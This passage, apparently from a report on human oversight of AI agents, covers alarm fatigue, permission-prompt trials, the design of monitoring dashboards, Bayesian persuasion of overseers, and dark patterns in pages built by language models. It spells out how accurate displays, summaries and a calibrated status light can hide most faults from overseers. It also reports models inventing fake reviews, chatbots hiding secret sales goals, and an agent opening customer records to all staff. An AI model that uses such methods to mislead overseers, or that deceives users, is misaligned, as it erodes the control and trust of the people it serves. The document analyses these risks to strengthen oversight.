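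Changing an alert's appearance is easy, especially when an AI system builds the display, but it solves only part of the problem. If 98% of a monitor's alerts are false, a new design gets the engineer to look again, but 98% of the alerts are still false. Varying the design also removes useful cues, because people who know that a red bar always means exposed data can recognise the problem without reading. The obvious compromise is to keep colours and positions fixed for each level of severity and change the appearance only of the few alerts where a reflexive click would do real damage.

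### The Milford Haven alarm flood

Alarms can overload people even when every alarm is correct. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In a plant upset, one fault pushes temperatures, pressures and levels out of range across the site. Each sets off its own alarm, and together the alarms hide the fault that started them.

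Other plants have had similar numbers of alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with 300 or 400 alarms a day and investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

Industry guidance now recommends limits on how many alarms a control room should produce. The best-known guide is Publication 191, now in its fourth edition (2024), from EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists the main limits from this guide and related standards. In normal running, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two counts as poor. The target for the worst ten minutes is at most ten alarms. Above that rate, the operator is in an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in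 ten minutes. The system should spend less than 1% of its time in this state. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

The limit of one alarm per ten minutes is based on how long an operator needs to deal with an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant recover. HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response, so even an accurate alert would fall short of that standard if it gave the overseer nothing to do.

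By these limits, Monitor A from the earlier example would be a poor alarm system, because its 204 alerts over an eight-hour day come to more than four every ten minutes. Monitor B's 13 alerts a day are well within the limits. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that other industries need to calibrate the figures to their own conditions. An alert about an agent may take a minute or an hour to settle. A company can still use the method by measuring how long a proper response takes and working out how many alerts its overseers can handle.

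A daily average would still hide floods of alerts. If a shared database fails and forty agents each try their own way around the problem, the overseer may get forty true alerts in a few minutes. Grouping them under the database failure gives the overseer one problem to solve. But an agent that did something worse than the others would be in the same group, so the overseer also has to rely on whoever wrote the grouping rule.

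### One dangerous command among routine ones

Approval requests can wear people down too. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

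Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that compared the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. This was a planted fault, a problem inserted on purpose to test whether people notice it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

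The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
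| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' checks to the classifier's would have caught only six more commands, for a total of 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They rejected six, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would overestimate how much a human check adds.

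Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. All three causes of alarm fatigue predict such a decline, since every earlier prompt had been harmless, the prompts looked alike, and the testers had a job to finish. But each tester faced only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor chose the positions at random, testers who got through 50 or more prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

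The decline within sessions explains little of the gap between people and software. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143, still far short of 937. Five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to tire of the prompts. Some probably already had the habit of approving from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, which a rest would not have changed.

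The testers' task probably matters as well. Volunteers in the visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but Anthropic's testers were writing software and had no instructions to look for anything. Their situation was close to that of a developer who approves commands while working, and much less like that of an overseer whose whole job is to review them.

The other limits mostly affect the absolute numbers. Testers had nothing real to lose in a test environment and may have been careless, which would make people look worse than they are at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which would make people look better. One planted command per person is too little to show much about how individuals differ or whether they would be more careful after catching one. The trial also gives no false alarm rate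 for the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had reported that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was changing the default. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be explained by modest flaws in the trial's design, but no outside group has repeated the trial yet. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to click "OK" does not keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

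Records of real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and the risks they took.

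### Permission prompts and plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in an earlier article. When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, they reject 39%. The higher rejection rate doesn't by itself show that plans are the better design or that people review them properly.

The figures don't establish that, because a rejection rate isn't a detection rate. Most permission prompts are for routine commands, and if fewer than 3% of them deserve rejection, a careful reviewer would approve more than 97%. People have many more reasons to reject a plan, including ones unrelated to safety, such as using the wrong software library, misunderstanding the request or being longer than necessary. To compare the two designs, Anthropic would have to plant equally dangerous steps in plans and in permission prompts and count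 how many of those steps people caught in each.

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts can't be explained by users approving whatever Claude Code shows them, because they reject two in five plans. Several features of plans could explain the difference. Users see a plan before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, whereas rejecting a command interrupts a half-finished job. They also make only one decision about a plan but may face dozens of permission prompts, and a plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't.

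But approving plans would not replace watching what agents do. In the sales report example, the agent opened the customer database because its script failed at 2:14 a.m. The plan the engineer approved the previous afternoon could have been sensible and complete, with no mention of access settings.

People who tire of prompts can also turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%. It puts rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which give the agent almost the same freedom, at another 43%. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again", and a quarter of interactive sessions began with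 permission checks switched off.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting, and in some cases hospital staff had deliberately disabled alarms. If people switch off approval prompts in the same way, approval statistics won't show it, because those people no longer approve or reject anything. A company that measures how carefully people answer prompts should also measure how many people still receive them. If people can only choose between a prompt for every command and no prompts, many will eventually choose no prompts. The interface can help by making narrow exceptions as easy to create as broad ones.

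### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each request uses up some attention, sending a person more of them could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guard scores an agent's actions for risk, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

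r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, s is how much reliability falls with each request beyond C, and r_min is the lowest level it can reach. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. Reliability falls to 80% at the 35th request and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

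Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents. He had labelled the actions himself and deliberately weighted the set towards hard cases. A dangerous action could get through if the guard allowed it or the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
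|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds of actions. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes. When Turan instead scored the same guard using a table of penalties that assumed reviewers never made mistakes, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

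This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan says the pattern follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The numbers for capacity, decline and floor do not come from measurements of people, and reliability in the formula never recovers, even after a night's sleep. The simulation can show that more escalation might reduce safety, and under what conditions, but not that it does so in any real company.

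Under this formula, extra requests do harm only by tiring the reviewer before dangerous requests arrive. Between the 26th request and the 65th, each harmless request that arrives ahead of a dangerous one lowers the chance of catching the dangerous one by two percentage points. Sending an additional action to the reviewer does not directly reduce the number of dangerous actions caught, because the guard would have let that action through, while even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, the additional requests would come last, and escalating everything would do no harm in this model.

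An overseer reading yesterday's log can review items in ranked order, but one approving commands while agents wait usually can't, because nobody knows what the agents will ask next. This is a reason to keep live approval requests few and move lower-risk items to a ranked review afterwards, at least where an action can be undone.

Turan's model mainly represents overload. Two thirds of the actions in it are dangerous, so its reviewer would have little reason to learn that requests are usually harmless. Real overseers see far fewer dangerous actions, so they would probably learn to take requests less seriously as well as tire of them. Anthropic's trial is the closest measured equivalent of Turan's curve. The measured rate fell from 17% to 5% over about 50 prompts, so Turan's assumption of decline looks reasonable, but the low starting rate doesn't support his assumption that a fresh reviewer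 catches everything.

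## How an accurate display can mislead through salience and framing

Even rested overseers with plenty of time can misjudge a system, because a display that contains no false statements may still draw their attention to the wrong things.

### Two dashboards for one day

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent from the sales report example takes 1,000 actions, 8 of which break company policy. On each of the previous 29 days it took 1,000 actions and broke policy twice. One of Tuesday's breaches opened the customer database to all staff, and the other seven were minor. Six of the eight were among the day's 40 actions that involved customer data. An AI system could build either of the following dashboards from the same raw record.

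| Design choice | Calm dashboard | Urgent dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Newest action first | Most serious breach first |
| Colour | Green if at least 99% of actions followed policy | Red if any breach exposed customer data |
| Grouping | "23 configuration changes" | "Customer data: 6 breaches in 40 actions" |
| Averaging | Mean suspicion score, 0.05 | Highest suspicion score, 0.60 |
| Chart axis | Share of actions that followed policy, 0 to 100% | Breaches a day, 0 to 10 |
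| Default time window | Last 30 days | Today, beside a typical day |
| Wording | "Permissions updated to complete task" | "Agent opened customer records to all staff" |

Every entry is true, but an overseer would probably close the calm dashboard within seconds and start an inquiry after seeing the urgent one. Changing one feature of the calm dashboard at a time shows what each feature contributes to this difference.

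The access change happened at 2:14 a.m. If the agent worked steadily all day, about 900 actions came after it. With the newest actions listed first, 25 to a screen, the change is about 36 screens down, while sorting by seriousness puts it at the top. The green badge would stay green with up to ten breaches a day, whatever they were. Grouping by type of action puts the access change with 22 other configuration changes. Grouping by data shows that 15% of the actions on customer data broke policy, compared with 0.2% of the rest.

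Averages and long time windows dilute a rare event. If the other 999 actions have a mean suspicion score of 0.05, one action with a score of 0.6 raises the mean to 0.0506, which still rounds to 0.05. Over 30 days the agent followed policy in 99.8% of its actions, and the rounded figure is the same if Tuesday is left out.

The range of a chart's axis affects how large a change looks. On a chart 10 cm tall that runs from 0 to 100%, the fall from 99.8% to 99.2% is 0.6 mm. On an axis from 99% to 100%, it is 6 cm. Many researchers would object to the second chart because it violates the statistician Edward Tufte's principle of graphical integrity, which *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier, 2019) describes as the principle that visual proportions should match the true ones. The first chart follows this principle, but so does a chart of breaches from 0 to 10, on which the rise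 from two to eight takes up 6 cm. The principle doesn't determine whether to plot successes or failures, and that choice matters most for rare events. *ChartAttack* (2026), a study of charts made by language models, sensibly counts both overly broad and overly narrow axes as misleading.

The effects of these features also depend on one another. A red row 36 screens down is still out of sight, and plain wording inside a collapsed group goes unread. A company that tested each feature separately might wrongly conclude that none of them matters much.

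### How people read charts

*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey et al., 2015) tested four common distortions. Cutting off an axis, stretching or squashing a chart, and using area to show quantity can all make a difference look larger or smaller than it is, while inverting an axis can reverse the message. Ezera (2016), writing for the chart software company Infogram, reports 330 participants and calls the effects rather large. A student commentary with the same title as the paper reports that changing a line chart's proportions had the biggest effect. It suggests that readers can picture a complete axis more easily than the same line in a chart of another shape.

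A dashboard chart's proportions often depend on how much room the other panels leave. A wide, shallow panel flattens a rise in breaches even if nobody intended it. Pandey and colleagues' definition of a deceptive chart covers such cases because, according to *Avoiding Deception*, it applies to charts made "with or without an intent to deceive". Kirk, another writer on data visualisation, objects that deception implies a deliberate attempt. The broader definition is more useful for oversight, because an overseer can miss the rise whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

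A chart can mislead without distorting its data. University of Utah (2023) describes an analysis of 10,000 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19. One person shared a chart of deaths in Sweden from 2010 to 2020 as evidence that people were exaggerating the pandemic, although the 2020 figures were incomplete. A dashboard that compares a finished week with one still in progress can lead overseers to the same mistake.

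### How wording changes judgements of risk

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between the same options when the options are described differently. In the usual test, people choose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as gains, such as lives saved, or as losses, such as lives lost. People choose the safe option more often when the outcomes are described as gains.

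More information may weaken the effect of framing. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards with further facts before choosing. When they opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often with one wording than with the other, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. This would help overseers who open the raw record. However, the students decided how many cards to open, and each topic appeared with only one wording, so differences between students or topics could explain the result.

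Framing may matter most at the start. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that wording affected people's initial opinions on penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, but had no significant effect on how far they then changed their minds. If overseers behave the same way, a reassuring summary makes them less suspicious at first, and they need stronger evidence later to become as suspicious as they would have been after a neutral one.

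The wording of a report can also influence an AI system, such as a triage agent, that reads it before the overseer does. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked language models for advice on high-stakes decisions, wording the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The advice changed category in 32% of 6,644 cases, most often from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording. An agent that reports mainly what went well could therefore get a milder assessment from the model that triages its report.

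### Browser warnings

Experiments on browser warnings distinguish what people do from what they understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned the page that Google Chrome shows when someone may be intercepting a connection. They wanted people to understand the risk, or at least to turn back.

Researchers rewrote a warning's text in short, plain sentences and tested it in one-question surveys. In one survey, they asked what might happen to people who ignored the warning while checking their email. With the new text, 49% chose the right answer, compared with 38% for the old text. The question had only two possible answers, so people could have done as well by guessing. The new text did not help people identify which of their data was at risk.

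The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues then tested four versions on Chrome users, with more than 4,000 warnings for each version.

| Text | Design | Share of warnings after which people turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

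The text alone added about one percentage point, and the design added another 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% months later. Most users see at most one such warning a month, which may be why they did not grow used to it. The result for the yellow background surprised the team, which had considered yellow suitable for this level of risk. Designers of alerts should test their colour choices too.

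Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings reflected real attacks, so users who turned back more often weren't necessarily making better decisions. Their result applies to oversight interfaces too, where a bright "Restore old settings" button would probably lead overseers to restrict access more often, and a bright "Approve" button would probably lead them to approve more often, which comes close to a dark pattern. We couldn't tell from the number of clicks on either button whether overseers understood what they were clicking on.

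### Summaries and traces of AI work

Language models can change the tone of a text when they summarise it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had a model label news interviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22 to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summaries. The label went from negative to neutral in 9 to 13% of cases, from neutral to negative in 7 to 9%, and from negative to positive in fewer than 1%. The shift from negative to neutral is the dangerous one for an overseer, because a neutral summary of a serious breach gives them no reason to open the log.

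The final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) adds an experiment on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. The researchers chose summaries that changed the framing in extreme ways, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary. They also used small or old models, such as GPT-3.5, and current models may alter tone less often.

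Other studies of review summaries suggest which facts AI summaries are most likely to omit. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the website of the US Federal Trade Commission, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were too positive, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries on Amazon favour themes that recur across reviews. They are concerned that fake reviews get too much weight because they resemble one another. Favouring recurring themes would also make a summary more likely to omit a single serious event. If an agent's log has 400 entries about the sales report and one about access settings, a summary of its common themes will be about the sales report.

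Models have trouble with misleading charts too, which limits how much an overseer can rely on another model to check one. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) reports that misleading designs often fooled even advanced models, based on over 16,000 responses to 1,600 original and misleading charts. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) reports the same weakness across 19 models. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) still describes models as weak at recognising such charts, though better with strong guidance. Giving the checking model the numbers behind the chart would be safer than giving it a picture.

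*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested displays of an agent's work. In the first study, participants asked the agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

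In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was right. They correctly assessed 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. An accurate outline of sensible steps can reassure people even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

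For the third study, the researchers built an improved interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw a programming agent were also often highly confident while missing defects. Overseers' satisfaction with a display is therefore poor evidence that it works.

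### Steering an overseer who makes no mistakes

In all these experiments people overlooked or misread something, but *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone who controls what information a decision-maker gets can steer their decisions even if the decision-maker reasons perfectly and knows what the other person is doing. In its example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run and honestly reports the results can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

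The same reasoning applies to a status light. Suppose that 30% of an agent's jobs contain a fault. The overseer loses 4 units by letting a fault through and 1 unit by intervening in a sound job, so intervening is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. Without a display, every job has a 30% chance of a fault, so the overseer intervenes every time. The designer of the light wants as few interventions as possible.

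The designer first chooses a rule for the light and tells the overseer what it is. The light is green for every sound job and for a share x of faulty ones, and red for the other faulty jobs. The agent then does a job, the rule determines the colour, and the overseer decides whether to intervene. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault behind a green light is

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x)

The designer wants x, the chance that a faulty job gets a green light, to be as high as possible while keeping the share of green-lit jobs that are faulty at or below 20%. Setting that share to 20% gives x = 7/12, or 58.3%. Out of 1,000 jobs, 875 then get a green light, of which 700 are sound and 175 are faulty. The overseer intervenes in 12.5% of jobs instead of all of them. At exactly 20%, intervening and letting the job pass are equally good for the overseer, who is assumed to let it pass. The designer can avoid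 relying on this assumption by lowering x to 58%, which makes letting the job pass slightly better.

| Per 1,000 jobs | No display | Designer's light | Light that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 1,000 | 125 | 300 |
| Needless interventions | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Faults let through | 0 | 175 | 0 |
| Overseer's total cost | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The designer's light leaves the overseer no better or worse off than having no light. It prevents 700 needless interventions, but the overseer's loss from the 175 faults it lets through exactly offsets that gain. The designer gets all the benefit of the information. Customers may be worse off, because 175 faults now reach them instead of none.

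The light would also do well in some evaluations. It never raises a false alarm, so its alert precision is 100%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that, under the best rule for the designer, a person who takes the action the designer likes least is certain that it is right. Evaluators would discover that the light misses 58% of faults only if they checked jobs marked green.

### What the result depends on

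The designer must be unable to change the colour after seeing the job. Otherwise it would mark every faulty job green, a green light would again mean a 30% chance of a fault, and the overseer would go back to intervening every time. Fixed code can provide this commitment if the overseer can read it and confirm that it is the code in use. A language model that writes a new summary for each job does not. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer who can't commit never gains more than one who can, but their proof assumes that the audience draws the right conclusions. An overseer who believed that green always meant sound would let through every faulty job the designer marked green.

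The overseer also has to know how common faults are. If half of all jobs become faulty while the overseer still assumes 30%, a green light means a 37% chance of a fault, and 292 faults per 1,000 jobs get through. The overseer loses 1,167 units from these faults, compared with losing 500 by intervening every time. The share of red lights would rise from 12.5% to 21%, but the overseer would notice only by keeping count. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Bayesian persuasion*, raises the more basic doubt that anyone could list all the possible states of the world in most real cases, as the model requires.

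The overseer can reduce the number of hidden faults by being stricter. If the overseer intervenes whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, the designer can hide only 26% of faults, and 78 get through instead of 175. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the designer may as well reveal everything if the audience can also commit in advance to taking the action the designer likes least whenever any doubt remains. A company could adopt such a policy, but it would make many needless interventions until the designer complied.

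A second source of information helps less than it would if the light's rule stayed the same. Suppose another team's monitor catches half of all faults and raises no false alarms. Under the same rule, it would catch half of the 175 hidden faults, and 88 would get through. But when the monitor raises no alarm, the overseer's estimate of the chance of a fault falls from 30% to about 18%. A designer who anticipates this does best by showing green every time, and 150 faults then get through instead of 88.

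Access to the raw record can change the outcome even if the overseer never opens it. Suppose a check always reveals whether a job is faulty and lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.2 units. The overseer will check any green job with more than a 5% chance of a fault, because letting it pass would lower the payoff by more than 0.2 on average. To avoid checks, the designer has to keep the chance of a fault in a green job at or below 5%, so the payoff lost to a check determines how much the designer can hide.

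| Cost of a check | Highest chance of a fault behind a green light | Faults let through per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 37 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 78 |
| 0.8 or more | 20% | 175 |

*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a general result by Matyskova. When the audience can pay for more information, the designer can do just as well with a rule that gives the audience no reason to buy any. The audience's ability to check never helps the designer, and it can sometimes leave the audience worse off too.

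Because overseers have limited attention, each extra click between the light and the log, and each page of irrelevant entries, makes checking less worthwhile and lets the designer hide more faults. A system that learns from overseers' responses could arrive at this strategy by trial and error, without working it out. Hurried overseers won't calculate whether a check is worthwhile either. Chrome users made half of their decisions about connection warnings within 2.1 seconds, which is too little time to open a log or work out what a green light means.

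## Dark patterns in interfaces and in AI-generated designs

Online shops profit when people decide in a hurry, which gives them a reason to use dark patterns. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people to choices they would not make if informed and unhindered. For example, a site might let people subscribe with one click but require a phone call to cancel. Language models learned web design partly from pages with such features, so they might put them into an overseer's dashboard without anybody asking.

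### Types of dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010 with a list of eight types. In 2018, Gray and colleagues proposed five broader strategies. Nagging repeatedly interrupts people with a request. Obstruction makes an action harder than it needs to be, and forced action makes people do something extra before they can continue. Sneaking hides or delays information, while interface interference makes some choices more prominent than others.

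In 2019, Mathur and colleagues ran an automated search of about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on about 11% of them. Another team found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. Part of the gap exists because the automated search covered only text, so it missed patterns that depend on colour or size. Mathur and colleagues later sorted the harm to users into lost money, lost privacy, and wasted time and attention. The last matters most for overseers, who have little attention to spare.

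In 2024, Gray and colleagues merged 11 academic and official classifications of dark patterns into one. It adds social engineering, which exploits social pressure and common biases, such as with the message "only two left in stock", and it treats nagging as a kind of forced action. The main studies of AI-generated pages use this version.

### Whether a dark pattern requires intent

Researchers disagree about what makes a design a dark pattern. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Alse and colleagues, 2026) defines a dark pattern by intent, as an interface that somebody shaped to benefit its operator at the user's expense. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly refer to designers who "knowingly confuse users". *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a dark pattern by its effect, as a design that predictably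 moves people away from their own interests. Shi and colleagues chose this approach because it is often unclear whether anybody intended a language model's behaviour.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 describes dark patterns as practices that "materially distort or impair" people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) points out that under this description a designer can create a dark pattern unknowingly, for example by copying an existing page.

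Suppose the engineer's company asks an AI agent to build an approval screen for access changes. The agent preselects "Approve" because most forms in its training data had something preselected, and nobody at the company notices. If dark patterns require intent, this screen isn't one, since no person meant to steer the engineer. It would become one if the company learned that the default increased approvals and kept it anyway, even though the screen hadn't changed.

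If a dark pattern must cause harm, whether preselecting "Approve" counts as one depends on what the engineer approves. The default does no damage in a month when every request is harmless, so an investigator who looks only for damage has to wait for the first bad approval. If impaired choice is enough, the company can find out sooner by showing some overseers the screen with "Approve" preselected and others the screen with nothing preselected, planting a few faults, and comparing how many each group approves.

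Defining dark patterns by impaired choice is difficult because no screen is neutral. Something has to come first, and every button has a colour. Google's redesigned browser warning made the safe choice prominent and the other one hard to find, which is the same technique a shop uses when it hides "No thanks". Google's design clearly isn't a dark pattern if the definition requires the operator to gain at the user's expense. If the definition is impaired choice, somebody would have to establish what well-informed users would have chosen, and Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were about real attacks.

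Impaired choice is still the most useful definition for oversight, because a company can test for it without knowing what anybody intended. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but it is hard to establish from the outside. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave customer service chatbots a secret instruction to promote one of two options, such as a $150 travel voucher over a $420 refund. They then trained software to recognise which sales pushes came from such an instruction. When the instruction also told the chatbot to hide its goal, the software scored between 53% and 61% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Two people who tried the task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training did raise the software's score to 84% on models it had not seen.

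### How far dark patterns change decisions

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns by offering people a dubious service. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the aggressive versions made people angry and distrustful, while the mild ones often went unnoticed. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild versions, but every group was vulnerable.

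A company that relied on complaints to find bad oversight interfaces would therefore probably hear about an approval screen that nagged people ten times an hour but not about a preselected button. The size of the effect may be different for overseers. The participants made a single consumer decision, whereas an overseer makes many similar decisions, knows more about the subject and has a professional duty to get them right. But overseers who answer dozens of requests a day also have more chances to form a habit of accepting the default.

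### What language models add to web pages

Krauß and colleagues asked 20 people to build pages for an invented sneaker shop with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. Ten people made a product catalogue, and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person first requested a working page and then asked for two rounds of changes to sell more of the shop's own shoe or get more sign-ups. They had to keep their prompts neutral by not mentioning particular design elements, telling ChatGPT how to change them, or using words like "force". Three of the researchers then worked together to look for dark patterns in the first and last versions.

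Six of the 20 first versions and all 20 final versions contained at least one dark pattern. The final versions averaged five, with a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts (18 times) and visually prominent elements (17 times). ChatGPT also invented customer reviews and sales figures. It came close to a warning only once, when it suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box and added that this needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions".

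The increase from 6 pages to 20 came after participants asked for more sales, so it mainly shows how ChatGPT pursued a goal it was given. Krauß and colleagues also counted some debatable patterns, such as putting the shop's own shoe first on the page, which most shopkeepers would do. Fake reviews are a much clearer case, yet 17 of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their page, and when asked directly, only four raised moral concerns about features such as the fake reviews.

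The researchers then gave five participants' prompts to two other models. The final pages from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two to six dark patterns, and those from Gemini 1.5 Flash had zero to two. Gemini sometimes failed to make the changes it had proposed, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the goal given in the prompt from the models' default behaviour. They had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) generate 15 types of shop component, such as search panels and sign-up forms, and explain their designs. A third of the prompts gave no goal, a third listed usability principles, and a third listed business goals such as maximising sales. Four people with a background in interaction design labelled the results, and the researchers counted a dark pattern only if at least two of them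 agreed.

| Goal in the prompt | Components generated | Components with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 189 (52.5%) |
| Usability | 360 | 168 (46.7%) |
| Business | 360 | 246 (68.3%) |

The first row is the best evidence that models add deceptive features unasked, but there are two reasons to treat 52.5% with caution. Every prompt told the models to make the component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", and real shops use dark patterns. The labels also cover features that vary widely in seriousness. The most common was colour meant to influence people, such as a red button to create urgency, and the labellers relied partly on the models' explanations to identify it. Another was a sign-up form with no privacy policy. The researchers did not test whether any component changed a shopper's decision.

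The rates for individual components are more informative for oversight than the average. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive design, but only 5 of the 72 order-tracking displays did. Of the 15 components, order tracking is the most like a monitoring dashboard, because its purpose is to report status rather than to sell. The component most like a stop button is the form for cancelling a membership, and 59 of 72 of those contained a deceptive design. Some offered only a "Pause Membership" option and no way to cancel. If these comparisons hold, a company should worry more about the controls beside an AI-built status page than about the page itself.

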